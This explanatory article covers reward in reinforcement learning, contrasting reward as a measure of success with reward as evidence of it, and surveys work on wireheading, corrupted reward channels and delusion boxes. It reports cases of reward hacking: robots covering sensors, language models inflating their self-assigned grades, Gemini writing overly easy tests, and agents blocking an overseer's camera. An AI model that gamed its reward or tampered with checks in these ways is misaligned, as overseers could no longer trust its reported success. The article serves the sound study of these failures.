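# Reward as the Measure of Success and Reward as Evidence of Success in Reinforcement Learning Agents

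## What does reward do in a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its environment changes, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it more often takes actions that lead to high total reward. Engineers have used this method to train programs that play backgammon and Go, to control robots, and to adjust language models after their initial training on text.

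Reward is a reinforcement learning agent's standard of success and also its evidence of whether it has met that standard. Ordinary algorithms use one number for both, but one could build an agent that treats the number only as evidence about some other quantity that it pursues.

### A robot with a dirt sensor

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses a fictional office-cleaning robot to illustrate several kinds of machine-learning accident. A simpler version of that robot is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

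The office floor has ten tiles. At every time step, a program sends the robot one number, the share of tiles on which the robot's camera detects no dirt. The robot receives 0.7 when three tiles are visibly dirty and 1 when the floor is spotless.

The *state* is the part of the present situation that matters for what happens next: which tiles are dirty, where the robot stands, whether anything blocks the lens. The *actions* are the things the robot can do, such as sweeping, waiting or driving to another tile. A *policy* is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action. The *reward signal* is the number that arrives at a given step, such as 0.7. The *reward function* is the rule that produces this number from states and actions.

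The robot can only observe the dirt through a camera image, which may be incomplete or wrong. Engineers have good methods for agents that see only part of the state, but as Amodei and colleagues point out, most reinforcement learning systems still assume that the agent experiences the reward directly, so the robot treats its reward of 0.7 as certain even when it is unsure about the state of the floor.

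A good policy has to look beyond the next reading, since driving across the room may earn nothing now and a great deal later. The quantity that the agent maximises is therefore the *return*, a sum of all future rewards in which later ones count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away counts 90 per cent as much as one at the next step, and the discounted sum stays finite even if the robot runs for ever. Suppose five tiles are dirty and the robot can sweep two per step. If no new dirt falls, the next readings are 0.7, then 0.9, then 1 at every later step. Discounted to the step where it begins, the endless run of ones adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the return is 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.61. In a real office dust falls at random and wheels slip, so the agent can only maximise the *expected* return, which is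 the average over possible outcomes.

### Learning from one reading

The robot cannot wait forever to learn its return, so many algorithms keep a running estimate of the return from each state. The *value function* V(s) is the return the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy from there. Reward concerns only the present step, so a state with a low reward can have a high value if high rewards usually follow it.

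Because the return is a sum, it splits into the next reward plus the discounted return from the state after that. Correct values therefore satisfy, on average,

V(s) = r + γV(s′),

where s′ is the next state. If the two sides disagree, the estimate on the left needs correction. The *temporal-difference update* measures the disagreement and removes a fraction of it:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), then V(s) ← V(s) + αδ.

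The number δ is the temporal-difference error, and α is the learning rate, a small positive fraction.

Say the robot starts with poor estimates: 5 for the floor with five dirty tiles, and 6 for the floor with three. It sweeps, the floor goes from five dirty tiles to three, and the reading is 0.7. Then

δ = 0.7 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 1.1.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for the first state rises from 5 to 5.11 because the outcome was better than the old estimate implied. The next state's value of 6 was also an estimate, and it too will rise on later steps, towards its correct value of 9.9. Once it gets there and the first estimate reaches 9.61, the error is 0.7 + 0.9 × 9.9 − 9.61 = 0 and learning stops. For a fixed policy and a table with one entry per state, the estimates provably converge on the correct values if the agent visits every state enough times and the learning rate shrinks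 at a suitable pace.

The agent can then use these values to choose an action, by comparing the reward each action is likely to bring and the value of the state likely to follow. Some algorithms instead use δ directly, making an action more probable after a positive error and less probable after a negative one.

The reward r has two roles in this procedure. It is the new data that corrects the estimate, and it is also part of what is being estimated, since V(s) is defined as an expected sum of rewards. If a passing smear on the lens makes the program detect dirt on eight tiles when only three are dirty, the reading is 0.2, the error is 0.6 instead of 1.1, and the estimate moves to 5.06. The update contains no term for the possibility that the reading was mistaken. If a permanent smear makes one tile always look dirty, a spotless floor earns 0.9 per step and its value settles at 9. That is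 the correct value for this algorithm, because it estimates the sum of the readings, whether or not they match the actual state of the floor.

### The reward hypothesis

The *reward hypothesis*, proposed by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives.

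In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identify what a goal must be like for the reward hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories (sequences of observations and actions) and of gambles between histories. They prove that a reward that depends only on the latest step can express this ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions. Four are the standard axioms of expected-utility theory: the ranking covers every pair of options, has no cycles, stays the same when an identical third option is mixed into both sides, and, for any option ranked between two others, treats some gamble between those two as equally good. The fifth, called temporal γ-indifference, requires that adding the same step to the front of two histories scales the difference in worth between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

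When a step t is placed before a history h, the theorem gives the worth u of the combined history as u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). This has the same form as the robot's return, except that the discount may vary from step to step.

Bowling and colleagues show that an ordinary-looking goal, "maximise one total while keeping the average of another above a limit", can break the axioms on mixing and on break-even gambles. An instruction to clean as much as possible within an average energy budget may therefore have no exact translation into one reward. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the axioms require every pair of options to be comparable, so someone who thinks that happiness and justice have no common measure cannot express that view in a reward function. Still, the theorem has found acceptance as an answer to Sutton's question. *Illuminating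 the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), for example, describes the hypothesis as axiomatically settled and bases its criticism on other grounds.

The result shows that some reward function expresses any suitable goal, but it leaves open whether the equipment on a particular robot computes that function. Bowling and colleagues do distinguish between goals that belong to the agent and goals that belong to a designer. A designer has a separate stream of observations and sends the agent a number that reflects it. These observations may be richer than the agent's. For example, the office manager can look under the desks, while the robot has only its camera.

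### Number, program and purpose

In casual use, "reward" can mean the number that the robot receives, the program that computes the number, or the result that the designer hoped to get by writing it. In the office example, these are the 0.7, the tile counter, and a clean floor.

Reward and the success it is meant to track agree when all goes well, but they can differ for several reasons. One is that a program may run perfectly and still compute the wrong thing. Amodei and colleagues imagine a designer who notices that good cleaning normally goes with heavy use of bleach, and so rewards a robot for the bleach it consumes. The robot can then get its reward by pouring bleach down the drain. If the designer instead rewards the robot for each mess it removes, the robot has a reason to make messes. In a real case, a genetic algorithm, which is a search method modelled on natural selection, was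 meant to produce a circuit that kept time. It produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer.

In principle, a more careful program could close such gaps. Amodei and colleagues note that even when the agent sees only part of the state, some function of its whole record of actions and observations always matches the true objective. But that function often involves long and complicated dependencies between distant steps, which make it too hard to use in practice, so designers use something simple instead, such as counting visible dirt.

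The other kind of gap occurs when the formula is sound but the agent receives a different number from the one the formula should produce. Textbooks treat the reward as part of the environment, reasoning that it defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will. This is a modelling convention. In a physical machine, a sensor and some transistors compute the reward, and an agent that can act on its surroundings widely enough can act on those components too.

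### Wireheading

*Wireheading* means raising the reward reading by interfering with how it is produced, without achieving what the reading was meant to indicate. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trace the term to experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated their own brains instead of pursuing natural rewards such as food. James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954 that electrical stimulation of certain regions of the rats' brains acted as an extremely powerful reward. Rats with electrodes in those regions quickly learned to press a lever that delivered the current, and kept pressing it for long periods.

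The cleaning robot can do something similar by covering its camera lens with a piece of tape. The camera then detects no dirt, so the program reports ten clean tiles and the reading is 1 from the first step onwards. The return is 10, compared with 9.61 for sweeping. An agent that picks the policy with the larger expected sum of readings will cover the lens, provided it knows what the tape does.

The margin looks small because the imaginary floor stays clean once the robot has swept it. Africa and Ting prove a more general version. Suppose that one tampering action is always available and brings the maximum reading of 1, while the expected reading from honest actions never exceeds some lower figure. Then the best policy for collecting readings is to tamper at every step, however patient the agent is, and the agent loses at least the difference between the two figures with each honest step.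 This applies to an office where dust keeps falling, so that honest work averages at most 0.95. The result depends heavily on the assumption that tampering is always available and never punished.

Wireheading is one kind of *reward hacking*, in which an agent obtains high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. The bleach-pouring robot is a reward hacker but not a wireheader, because it does not tamper with the meter, which correctly records how much bleach it has used. The designer's mistake was to reward bleach use. The robot with the taped lens exploits no such mistake, since a count of dirty tiles is a reasonable measure of a dirty floor as long as the camera can see. A better reward formula would fix the bleach problem, but any formula that uses the camera's data remains vulnerable to the tape. To fix that, the designer has to protect the channel that carries the data or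 change how the agent uses the data.

Authors define "wireheading" differently. Amodei and colleagues reserve the term for an agent that tampers with the implementation of its reward, as when a game-playing agent interferes with the sensor that counts the score. They discuss the robot that closes its eyes separately, as a problem of goals that the agent can only partly observe. Africa and Ting use the wider definition given above, which covers any manipulation of how rewards are computed or observed and so includes the robot that closes its eyes. In another case, a robotic gripper learned to hover between a camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. Africa and Ting list this as ordinary reward hacking, although it is similar to putting tape on the camera's lens.

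Africa and Ting's own experiment is also a borderline case of wireheading. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own answer. In one condition the grade was the reward; in the other the models still wrote a grade, but the reward came from an outside score. When Llama summarised news articles for a reward that it set itself, the reward climbed to about 0.95 while measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. The grades exceeded accuracy by 0.92 on average when they determined the reward and by 0.55 when they had no effect on it, so more than half of the inflation was overconfidence that needed no incentive. Control over the reward could explain the remaining 0.37. Whether this counts as wireheading depends on what one takes the reward function to be. The reward channel was corrupt if the function is a measure of summary quality, but it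 worked as written if the function is a program that returns whatever number the model writes down.

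## What does it mean for reward to be evidence of success?

The cleaning robot learns from its readings and also tries to maximise their sum. A designer could instead have it use the readings as data and maximise something else. Paul de Font-Reaulx, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, drew this distinction under the handle paul dfr in comments on *Reward Function Design*, a December 2025 post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. On the *constitutive reading*, the agent is trying to get the reward signal itself. On the *evidential reading*, the agent is trying to get something it cannot observe, and the reward signal is information about how much of it there is.

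De Font-Reaulx developed the idea in a talk, *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), which compares reward with the perception of distance. The light that reaches a person's retina changes their estimate of how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree, not the light. If they learn that the tree is painted on a backdrop, they can disregard the impression of depth. Similarly, a reward signal could change an agent's estimate of how well things are going, and the agent could disregard the signal on learning that it came from a faulty source.

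### Target states and success metrics

Someone who walks to a shop for an ice cream has a goal in two senses. Eating the ice cream is a *target state*, a state of the world that the person's actions aim to bring about. The person must also have what de Font-Reaulx calls a *success metric*, a measure on which an ice cream scores well enough to justify the walk. Here, the metric is the value that a biological reward signal conveys when the person eats.

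Target states change as an agent learns. A person who tries pistachio and dislikes it stops going out for it, but the measure on which it scored badly hasn't changed. A robot may learn that dust gathers by the printer and start driving there every morning. Reaching the printer is then a target state, even though the reward function has no term for printers.

The distinction between target states and success metrics differs from the distinction between ends and means. A mathematician may want to prove a conjecture for its own sake and study a neighbouring field only because the proof requires it. Both the proof and the study are target states. The success metric helps explain how the mathematician came to want the proof.

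An agent that is still learning must weigh the best option it knows against untried options that might turn out better, and de Font-Reaulx argues that it needs a common measure to compare them. Target states alone, without a success metric, may be enough to describe a system that has stopped learning. Expected utility theory tends to obscure the need for a common measure. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues, for instance, starts from a ranking of possible histories and constructs a reward that reproduces it. The ranking already contains everything the agent wants, so the theorem doesn't require an account of how the agent came to want it.

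The constitutive and evidential interpretations disagree only about the success metric. Under the constitutive interpretation, an agent is a *signal maximiser*, which maximises the expected total of its future reward signals. Under the evidential interpretation, it is a *latent-objective maximiser*, which maximises the expected total of a hidden quantity and uses the reward signals to estimate that quantity. De Font-Reaulx treats whether a trained system cares about its reward at all as a separate question.

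### A hidden objective

The standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of the states, actions, reward function r and discount factor γ from the office example, together with the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. The function r both produces the readings and defines the return that the agent should maximise.

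De Font-Reaulx's version separates these jobs. A hidden parameter θ fixes a function u_θ(s, a, s′), which is the amount of success the agent achieves when action a takes it from state s to state s′. The talk calls this amount *basic value*. The name is slightly confusing, because basic value takes the place of the reward at a single step, while the value function V is still a long-run expected sum. The agent observes neither θ nor the basic value of any step. What it gets after each step is an observation o, and it has a belief about how likely each observation would be if a given θ were the true one:

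P(o | s, a, s′, θ).

This is the *observation model*. The observation could be a number from a tile counter or a complaint from the office manager. The simplest case, which de Font-Reaulx gave in the comments, is r = θ + ε, where θ is the worth of a particular thing, r is the reading, and ε is a random error that follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ².

The agent starts with a probability b(θ) for each hypothesis about θ. After each step it applies Bayes' rule:

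new b(θ) ∝ P(o | s, a, s′, θ) × old b(θ).

Hypotheses that made the observation likely gain probability, and the others lose it. The agent then chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ_θ b(θ) × E[u_θ(step 1) + γu_θ(step 2) + γ²u_θ(step 3) + … | π, θ].

To evaluate a policy, the agent calculates the return in basic value that the policy would bring under each hypothesis, then averages these returns, weighted by each hypothesis's probability. It has to choose one policy for all the hypotheses because it does not know which is true. If it instead averaged the best return achievable under each hypothesis, it would overestimate how well it can do.

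The readings do not appear in this sum. They affect the agent's choices only because they change b, and because a policy can respond to readings that arrive later. A signal maximiser's sum would have r in place of u_θ.

An ordinary MDP is the special case in which the reading always equals the basic value of the step and the agent knows this. The readings then add up to the total basic value under every policy, so a signal maximiser and a latent-objective maximiser rank all policies alike. The agent's beliefs about the sensor matter as well as the sensor's accuracy. An agent that believes its perfect sensor is noisy will learn more slowly than it should. An agent that is certain its bad sensor is perfect will treat every wrong reading as the true value, and will choose exactly as a signal maximiser with the same expectations would.

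### One update with numbers

Suppose the office robot can now polish the floor as well as sweep it. Each step of polishing has a fixed worth θ, which the robot cannot observe. Its initial belief is a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, so the variance is 0.04. The readings have an error with standard deviation 0.4, or variance 0.16. When both curves are of this kind, Bayes' rule reduces to

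new mean = old mean + K × (r − old mean),

where K is the variance of the belief divided by the sum of the two variances. Here K = 0.04/(0.04 + 0.16) = 0.2.

The robot polishes for one step and gets a reading of 0.9. Its estimate rises to 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.58, and the variance of its belief falls to 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032. If the robot knows that sweeping is worth 0.6 per step and looks only one step ahead, it goes back to sweeping, even though its only reading from polishing was 0.9. With a second reading of 0.9, K would be 0.032/0.192, or one sixth, and the estimate would rise to about 0.63, so the robot would switch to polishing. A robot that took its sensor to be exact would have raised its estimate to 0.9 and switched after the first reading.

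The formula looks like the temporal-difference update, with K as the learning rate and no future term. In this example, K goes from one fifth to one sixth to one seventh as readings come in, and a signal maximiser that started at 0.5 and used those learning rates would produce exactly the same estimates. It would be predicting the average reading, while the other robot would be estimating θ, but someone who saw only the numbers could not tell which robot produced them.

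The two differ when the agent learns how reliable a reading is. Suppose the robot finds out that grease on the sensor has raised the standard deviation of the error from 0.4 to 2. For the first reading, K would then be 0.04/4.04, or about 0.01, and a reading of 0.9 would move the estimate only to 0.504. The textbook temporal-difference rule would keep the same learning rate, because it has no observation model with which to account for the grease.

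An agent can sometimes learn a latent objective without applying Bayes' rule. De Font-Reaulx points out that the ordinary temporal-difference update is enough, under the usual conditions for a table of values, if the mean reading for every transition equals that transition's basic value. Random errors then cancel out over many steps, but a systematically misleading signal will still teach the agent the wrong values. For example, if the latent objective is healthy eating and the signal responds to sugar, the agent will learn to value sugar. Similarly, a Bayesian agent converges on the true θ only if its hypotheses and observation model describe the situation correctly and the evidence is not systematically misleading.

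### Does the hidden quantity have to exist?

De Font-Reaulx holds that the evidential reading does not commit its defenders to a real property of goodness that reward signals detect. Basic value is defined by its role in the agent's mind, as a single quantity that moves the agent to act more strongly the more of it the agent expects. In de Font-Reaulx's example, a man called Kurt tries to maximise holiness. An observer can explain everything Kurt does by his estimates of how holy various acts are, even if nothing is holy. De Font-Reaulx treats whether anything makes those estimates accurate as a separate question.

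This reply explains what Kurt is doing, but it gives up an assumption of the convergence results, that there is a true value of θ for the agent's beliefs to settle on. If there is no fact about which acts are holy, Kurt's beliefs have no true value to converge on, and there is no fact about whether his observation model is right. His beliefs may still settle, but only in the sense that his assumptions and evidence pick out one hypothesis. A designer can avoid this difficulty by choosing a latent objective about which there are facts, such as the share of office tiles that are really clean, whatever the camera shows.

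### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes said that neither reading matched how he used the term. He uses "reward function" to mean "whatever function occupies this particular slot" in a reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm gradually builds a trained agent, and how that agent relates to the reward function is a computer science question whose answer depends on the algorithm. Given unlimited time in a finite environment that the agent explores fully, most algorithms would produce an agent that maximises the function. In other settings, the trained agent might not even be aware of it.

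Byrnes was also unsure whose success the success metric was supposed to measure. In alignment work, success usually means that the AI is trying to do what its programmer wanted, so a success metric would be code whose output is high when the AI is trying to do that. Calling the two readings "interpretations" also implied that someone was interpreting, but Byrnes wanted to know what the code would do when run. Byrnes asked whether de Font-Reaulx could name one algorithm with a constitutive reward function and one with an evidential reward function, if both kinds existed.

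De Font-Reaulx used "success" to mean the agent's own success, the number whose expected total the agent maximises. A robot that earns reward by pouring bleach down the drain succeeds by that standard, even though it fails by its designer's. De Font-Reaulx also conceded that "interpretation" was probably a poor choice of word, because the claim was about a difference between algorithms, not how people describe them.

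The point about the slot holds up better. A designer could install the same tile counter in a signal maximiser and in a latent-objective maximiser, and both would receive the same readings. The agents would differ in whether they have hypotheses about θ and an observation model, and in which sum they maximise. So a reward function by itself is neither constitutive nor evidential, and it would be clearer to apply those words to agents. Byrnes can keep the slot definition and still make this distinction.

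But the slot definition also exposes an ambiguity. After every step, a latent-objective maximiser can compute how much basic value it expects that step to have had, given everything it has observed. A programmer could feed this number into the reward slot of an ordinary algorithm and let the algorithm treat the agent's beliefs as part of the state. By the rules of probability, the expected total of these estimates equals the expected total of basic value under any policy, so the ordinary algorithm would have the same best policies as the latent-objective maximiser. The resulting agent maximises the number in its reward slot, but it treats the tile counter's output as evidence. Whether it is constitutive or evidential therefore depends on which number counts as the reward signal. If it is the number that arrives from the sensor, the agent is evidential.

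### An algorithm of each kind

For the constitutive kind of agent, de Font-Reaulx offered temporal-difference learning as the algorithm. For the evidential kind, the comments include the formula r = θ + ε and a concession that no well-known algorithm fits it neatly. De Font-Reaulx thought one could adapt Bayesian reinforcement learning methods, such as BOSS. *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a robot learns what a person wants while trying to provide it, uses similar ideas, though the hidden quantity is usually the person's reward function.

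A more exact answer had been available since 2017. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues add a corruption function to the ordinary MDP. In each state, this function turns the true reward into the reward that the agent observes. The agent does not know which true rewards and corruptions it faces, so it has a probability b(μ) for each candidate world μ. Everitt and colleagues then define two agents with the same candidate worlds and the same beliefs:

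- the RL agent picks the policy π that maximises Σ_μ b(μ) × G_observed(μ, π);
- the CR agent picks the policy π that maximises Σ_μ b(μ) × G_true(μ, π).

The RL agent is a signal maximiser: it maximises G_observed, the expected total of observed rewards. The CR agent is a latent-objective maximiser: it maximises G_true, the expected total of true rewards. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits under the shower, so the robot gets the maximum reading of 1 whenever it stands there. If both agents think it 90 per cent likely that the shower's true reward is 0 and 10 per cent likely that it is 1, the RL agent counts a step in the shower as 1, while the CR agent counts it as 0.1, its expected true reward.

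These definitions meet Byrnes's request only in principle, because they state which policy each agent should choose but give no practical way to find it when there are many candidate worlds. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* treats a related problem, in which the agent never perceives its reward directly but can estimate it at any moment by running an experiment, though the experiment may have a downside. The post derives a bound on regret, which is how far the agent falls short of one that knew the facts from the start. So evidential agents have been defined precisely, and there is some theory of how well they can learn, but, as de Font-Reaulx admits, none of the familiar algorithms is a clean example.

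Byrnes raised a related difficulty in reply to another commenter. Designing a reward function means writing executable code, but accounts of what should motivate an AI are usually in ordinary language. Those that use mathematics tend to leave out how to find the right variables. An AI that learns its own model of the world will have many internal variables, and someone must work out which of them represent, for example, a human or a shutdown switch. Byrnes added that a designer who had put the right motivation into code would have little need for a reward function, and could give the motivation directly to the part of the AI that makes plans.

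The same complaint applies to the parameter θ, since writing the symbol is much easier than writing a program that represents every serious hypothesis about what a well-kept office is. A defender of the evidential design can reply to Byrnes's last point that the designer keeps the reward signal because they cannot write down the right objective, and hopes the agent will learn it from the readings. The designer still has to write code for the hypotheses and the observation model, though this is a smaller task than specifying the objective itself.

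### Dewey, Hibbard and Russell

Daniel Dewey proposed a general form of the idea in *Learning what to value* (2011). Dewey argued that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. Dewey's alternative was a *value learner*, an agent that starts without knowing its utility function, which scores how good outcomes are, and learns it from evidence. The agent gives each candidate utility function a probability and maximises the average utility, weighted by those probabilities. The designer doesn't need to know which candidate is correct, but must specify what counts as evidence for one over another. In the later vocabulary, the utility function is the latent objective and the designer supplies the observation model.

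Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011; journal version 2012) proposes scoring the state of the world, as the agent's learned model represents it, instead of the agent's observations. Hibbard was responding to Dewey and to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who had shown that reinforcement learning agents would choose to use a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. A cleaning robot designed Hibbard's way would estimate from its camera image how dirty the floor is and prefer plans that lead to a clean floor. It could be uncertain whether the floor is clean but not whether clean floors are good, while Dewey's value learner can be uncertain about both.

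A designer who wants to score a learned model must write the utility function before the model exists, and so cannot simply point to the variable that stands for the floor. Hibbard suggested writing a specification that will match the right objects once the agent has learned to represent them. Byrnes thinks most mathematical proposals leave out this matching problem. Hibbard's agents also fit the evidential reading only loosely. As Hibbard remarked in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), agents outside reinforcement learning have no reward signals. They treat observations as evidence about the world, but those observations include no special number that could count as evidence of success.

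Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, applied the idea to the reward signal. In his January 2017 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, he wrote that "reward signals are not actual rewards". His essay *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* gives the reasoning. The formal model of reinforcement learning assumes that reward reaches the agent from outside its environment. But when a person rewards a robot, both are part of the same environment, and the person is only choosing a number. That choice is an action, and like other actions it reveals something about the person's preferences. It may also be mistaken, since people cannot always put an accurate number on how good something was. Russell infers that the robot receives only evidence about the reward. Like de Font-Reaulx after him, he concluded that an agent built on this understanding would have no reason to wirehead.

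For Russell, the hidden quantity is a particular human's reward function, which the robot adopts as its own measure of success. De Font-Reaulx's basic value belongs to the agent and need not match anyone else's preferences. Russell's choice makes the robot's success and the person's success the same by definition. It also gives the robot's beliefs something to be right or wrong about, as long as the person has reasonably definite preferences. The robot does not copy the person's wants, however. A household robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning should not come to want coffee. Its success metric is the owner's reward, and bringing the owner coffee becomes one of its target states. If the owner drank tea, a robot with the same success metric would learn to bring tea.

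## When do the two readings make an agent act differently?

The two polishing robots produced the same estimates as long as their sensor worked as they believed it did. They would also make the same choices under many kinds of sensor error.

### Errors that average out

Suppose each reading is the true worth of the step plus an error, r = u_θ + ε, and the error averages zero in every state, after every action and whatever has happened before. The expected return of any policy then splits into two parts:

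E[r₁ + γr₂ + …] = E[u₁ + γu₂ + …] + E[ε₁ + γε₂ + …].

The last term is zero for every policy, so a signal maximiser and a latent-objective maximiser with the same beliefs rank all policies in the same order. This includes policies that try an unfamiliar action to learn about it, so neither agent has more reason to explore than the other.

The argument only holds for agents that maximise average payoff. Suppose a designer makes the agent cautious by having it subtract the variance of its payoff from the mean. Two jobs are each worth 0.5, but one has a perfect sensor and the other's sensor has an error with a standard deviation of 0.4. The cautious signal maximiser scores the jobs at 0.5 and 0.5 − 0.16 = 0.34, so it avoids the job with the noisy sensor. The cautious latent-objective maximiser scores both at 0.5, because the noise does not affect what the job is worth.

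De Font-Reaulx's convergence condition for temporal-difference learning requires the same of the signal, and the sugar example violates it. Say a salad is worth 0.8 for health and gives a sweetness signal of 0.3, while a doughnut is worth 0.2 and gives 0.9. The signal maximiser picks the doughnut, although the salad is healthier. De Font-Reaulx also describes a person who wants a doughnut, reads on the label that it has 600 calories, and wants it less. A latent-objective maximiser could respond this way, but a signal maximiser would not, because the label doesn't change how sweet the doughnut will taste.

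An average error of zero is sufficient for agreement, but some biased sensors don't change the agent's behaviour either. If every reading is 0.1 too high and the task has a fixed length, each policy gains the same bonus, so their ranking doesn't change. But if the robot can decide when to stop, an extra minute of pointless sweeping that is truly worth −0.05 would be measured as 0.05, so the signal maximiser would keep sweeping.

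A similar calculation applies to the automatic checkers that mark a language model's answers right or wrong during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes such a checker by two error rates: ρ⁺, the chance that it accepts a wrong answer, and ρ⁻, the chance that it rejects a right one. If these rates are the same for all answers, the average reading for an answer of true reward r* (0 or 1) is

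ρ⁺ + J × r*, where J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

With ρ⁺ = 0.2 and ρ⁻ = 0.1, right answers receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2. These rewards are biased, but they are still higher on average for right answers whenever J is above zero. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reproduced the predicted boundary at J = 0 in experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise. When J was above zero, noise mainly changed how long learning took.

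Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, put a bound on that delay. They replace each reading with a corrected number whose average equals the true reward. If the sensor flips 10 per cent of zeros and ones, a reading of 1 becomes 1.125 and a reading of 0 becomes −0.125. A true reward of 1 then yields 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 on average. They prove that Q-learning with these corrected numbers converges on the best policy for the true reward. Q-learning is a temporal-difference method that keeps a value for each action in each state. Compared with an error-free sensor, their upper bound on the number of samples is about 1.6 times as large when the sensor flips 10 per cent of readings and 6.25 times as large when it flips 30 per cent. The correction requires the error rates, which are a simple observation model.

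All of this assumes that the agent cannot influence the errors. *Checking the Checkers* calls an error random if, among equally correct answers, it is unrelated to the question and the answer. It calls an error systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as a keyword. A model can learn to cause a systematic error by including the keyword, but it has no way to cause a random one.

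### Errors that the agent can reach

Let bias(s, a) be the average error when the agent takes action a in state s. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weight F(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take action a in state s. Applied to a faulty sensor, this gives

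expected total of readings − expected total of true worth = Σ F(s, a) × bias(s, a).

A policy that spends more time where the sensor reads too high gets more reward from the sensor's error, and only an agent that treats reward as the measure of success counts that extra reward as success.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may randomise its actions freely, any two reward functions that rank policies differently will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless one of the functions is indifferent between all policies. The disagreement may never matter, because both functions can still have the same best policy. Whether such a pair exists also depends on which policies are available. In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. If the reward leaves out only the kitchen, no two sets of rooms are ranked in opposite orders.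 If it counts only the attic, then cleaning the attic alone gives a reward of 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms gives a reward of 0 and is worth 2. An agent that had to choose between these two plans would clean the attic if it maximised reward and the other two rooms if it maximised true worth.

Tampering with a sensor is an extreme case. Suppose each step of cleaning is worth 0.8 and gives a reward of 0.8. Covering the sensor takes one step, which is worth 0 and gives a reward of 0. After that, the robot cannot find any dirt, so each step is worth 0 but gives a reward of 1. Without discounting, the totals are as follows.

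| Steps available | Readings from cleaning | Readings from covering | True worth of cleaning | True worth of covering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 0 |

With one step available, both agents clean. With ten, the signal maximiser covers the sensor for a total of 9, and the latent-objective maximiser cleans for a total of 8, provided it does not mistake the tampered readings for genuine ones. The signal maximiser's two options tie at five steps, and it covers the sensor only if it has more. If the robot runs forever with a discount factor γ, covering yields γ/(1 − γ) in readings and cleaning yields 0.8/(1 − γ), so the signal maximiser tampers if γ is above 0.8. In Africa and Ting's theorem, how much the agent valued later rewards made no difference, because tampering gave the maximum reward immediately. Here tampering takes a step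 to set up, so a signal maximiser that values later rewards too little cleans instead.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) observed this effect of the planning horizon in a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. An agent is meant to push one block into a hole. It gets a reward of 1 for each block that goes in and loses 0.01 per step, and the episode ends when a camera sees a block enter the hole. There are two blocks, so an agent can block the camera's view with one and then push both into the hole. The researchers also rewarded the agents for steps that an overseer would expect to be useful later. An agent that maximised only the reward for its next step pushed a single block into the hole, as intended, but agents with a long enough planning horizon blocked the camera.

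Every agent in that experiment was a signal maximiser. The short-sighted one acted as a latent-objective maximiser would have, so good behaviour near a vulnerable sensor is weak evidence about what an agent is maximising. The two would act differently if an agent could tamper and collect the reward in one step. Farquhar and colleagues say their method gives no protection against reward hacks of that kind.

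The same pattern appeared in a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. It earned high reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. When training gave the test-writing step no credit for reward earned at the code-writing step, the model earned less reward but wrote better code.

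An agent that tampers with its reward may still do the task. If the robot could still clean with its sensor covered, a signal maximiser would get 1 per step whether it cleaned or not, so it would have no reason to prefer either. When Africa and Ting rewarded Mistral-7B with the grades it gave its own arithmetic answers, the model inflated the grades but still got about 75 per cent of the answers right.

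### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) place the delusion box between the agent and the rest of the world. At every step the agent can send the box a program that can replace any incoming observation, including the reward, with another. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

An agent that maximises its readings will program the box to report a reward of 1 for ever, once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be its probability that there is a box, and r̄ its average reading if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Using the box brings at least P per step on average. Leaving it alone brings at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn perfect readings in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once

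P > 1/(2 − r̄).

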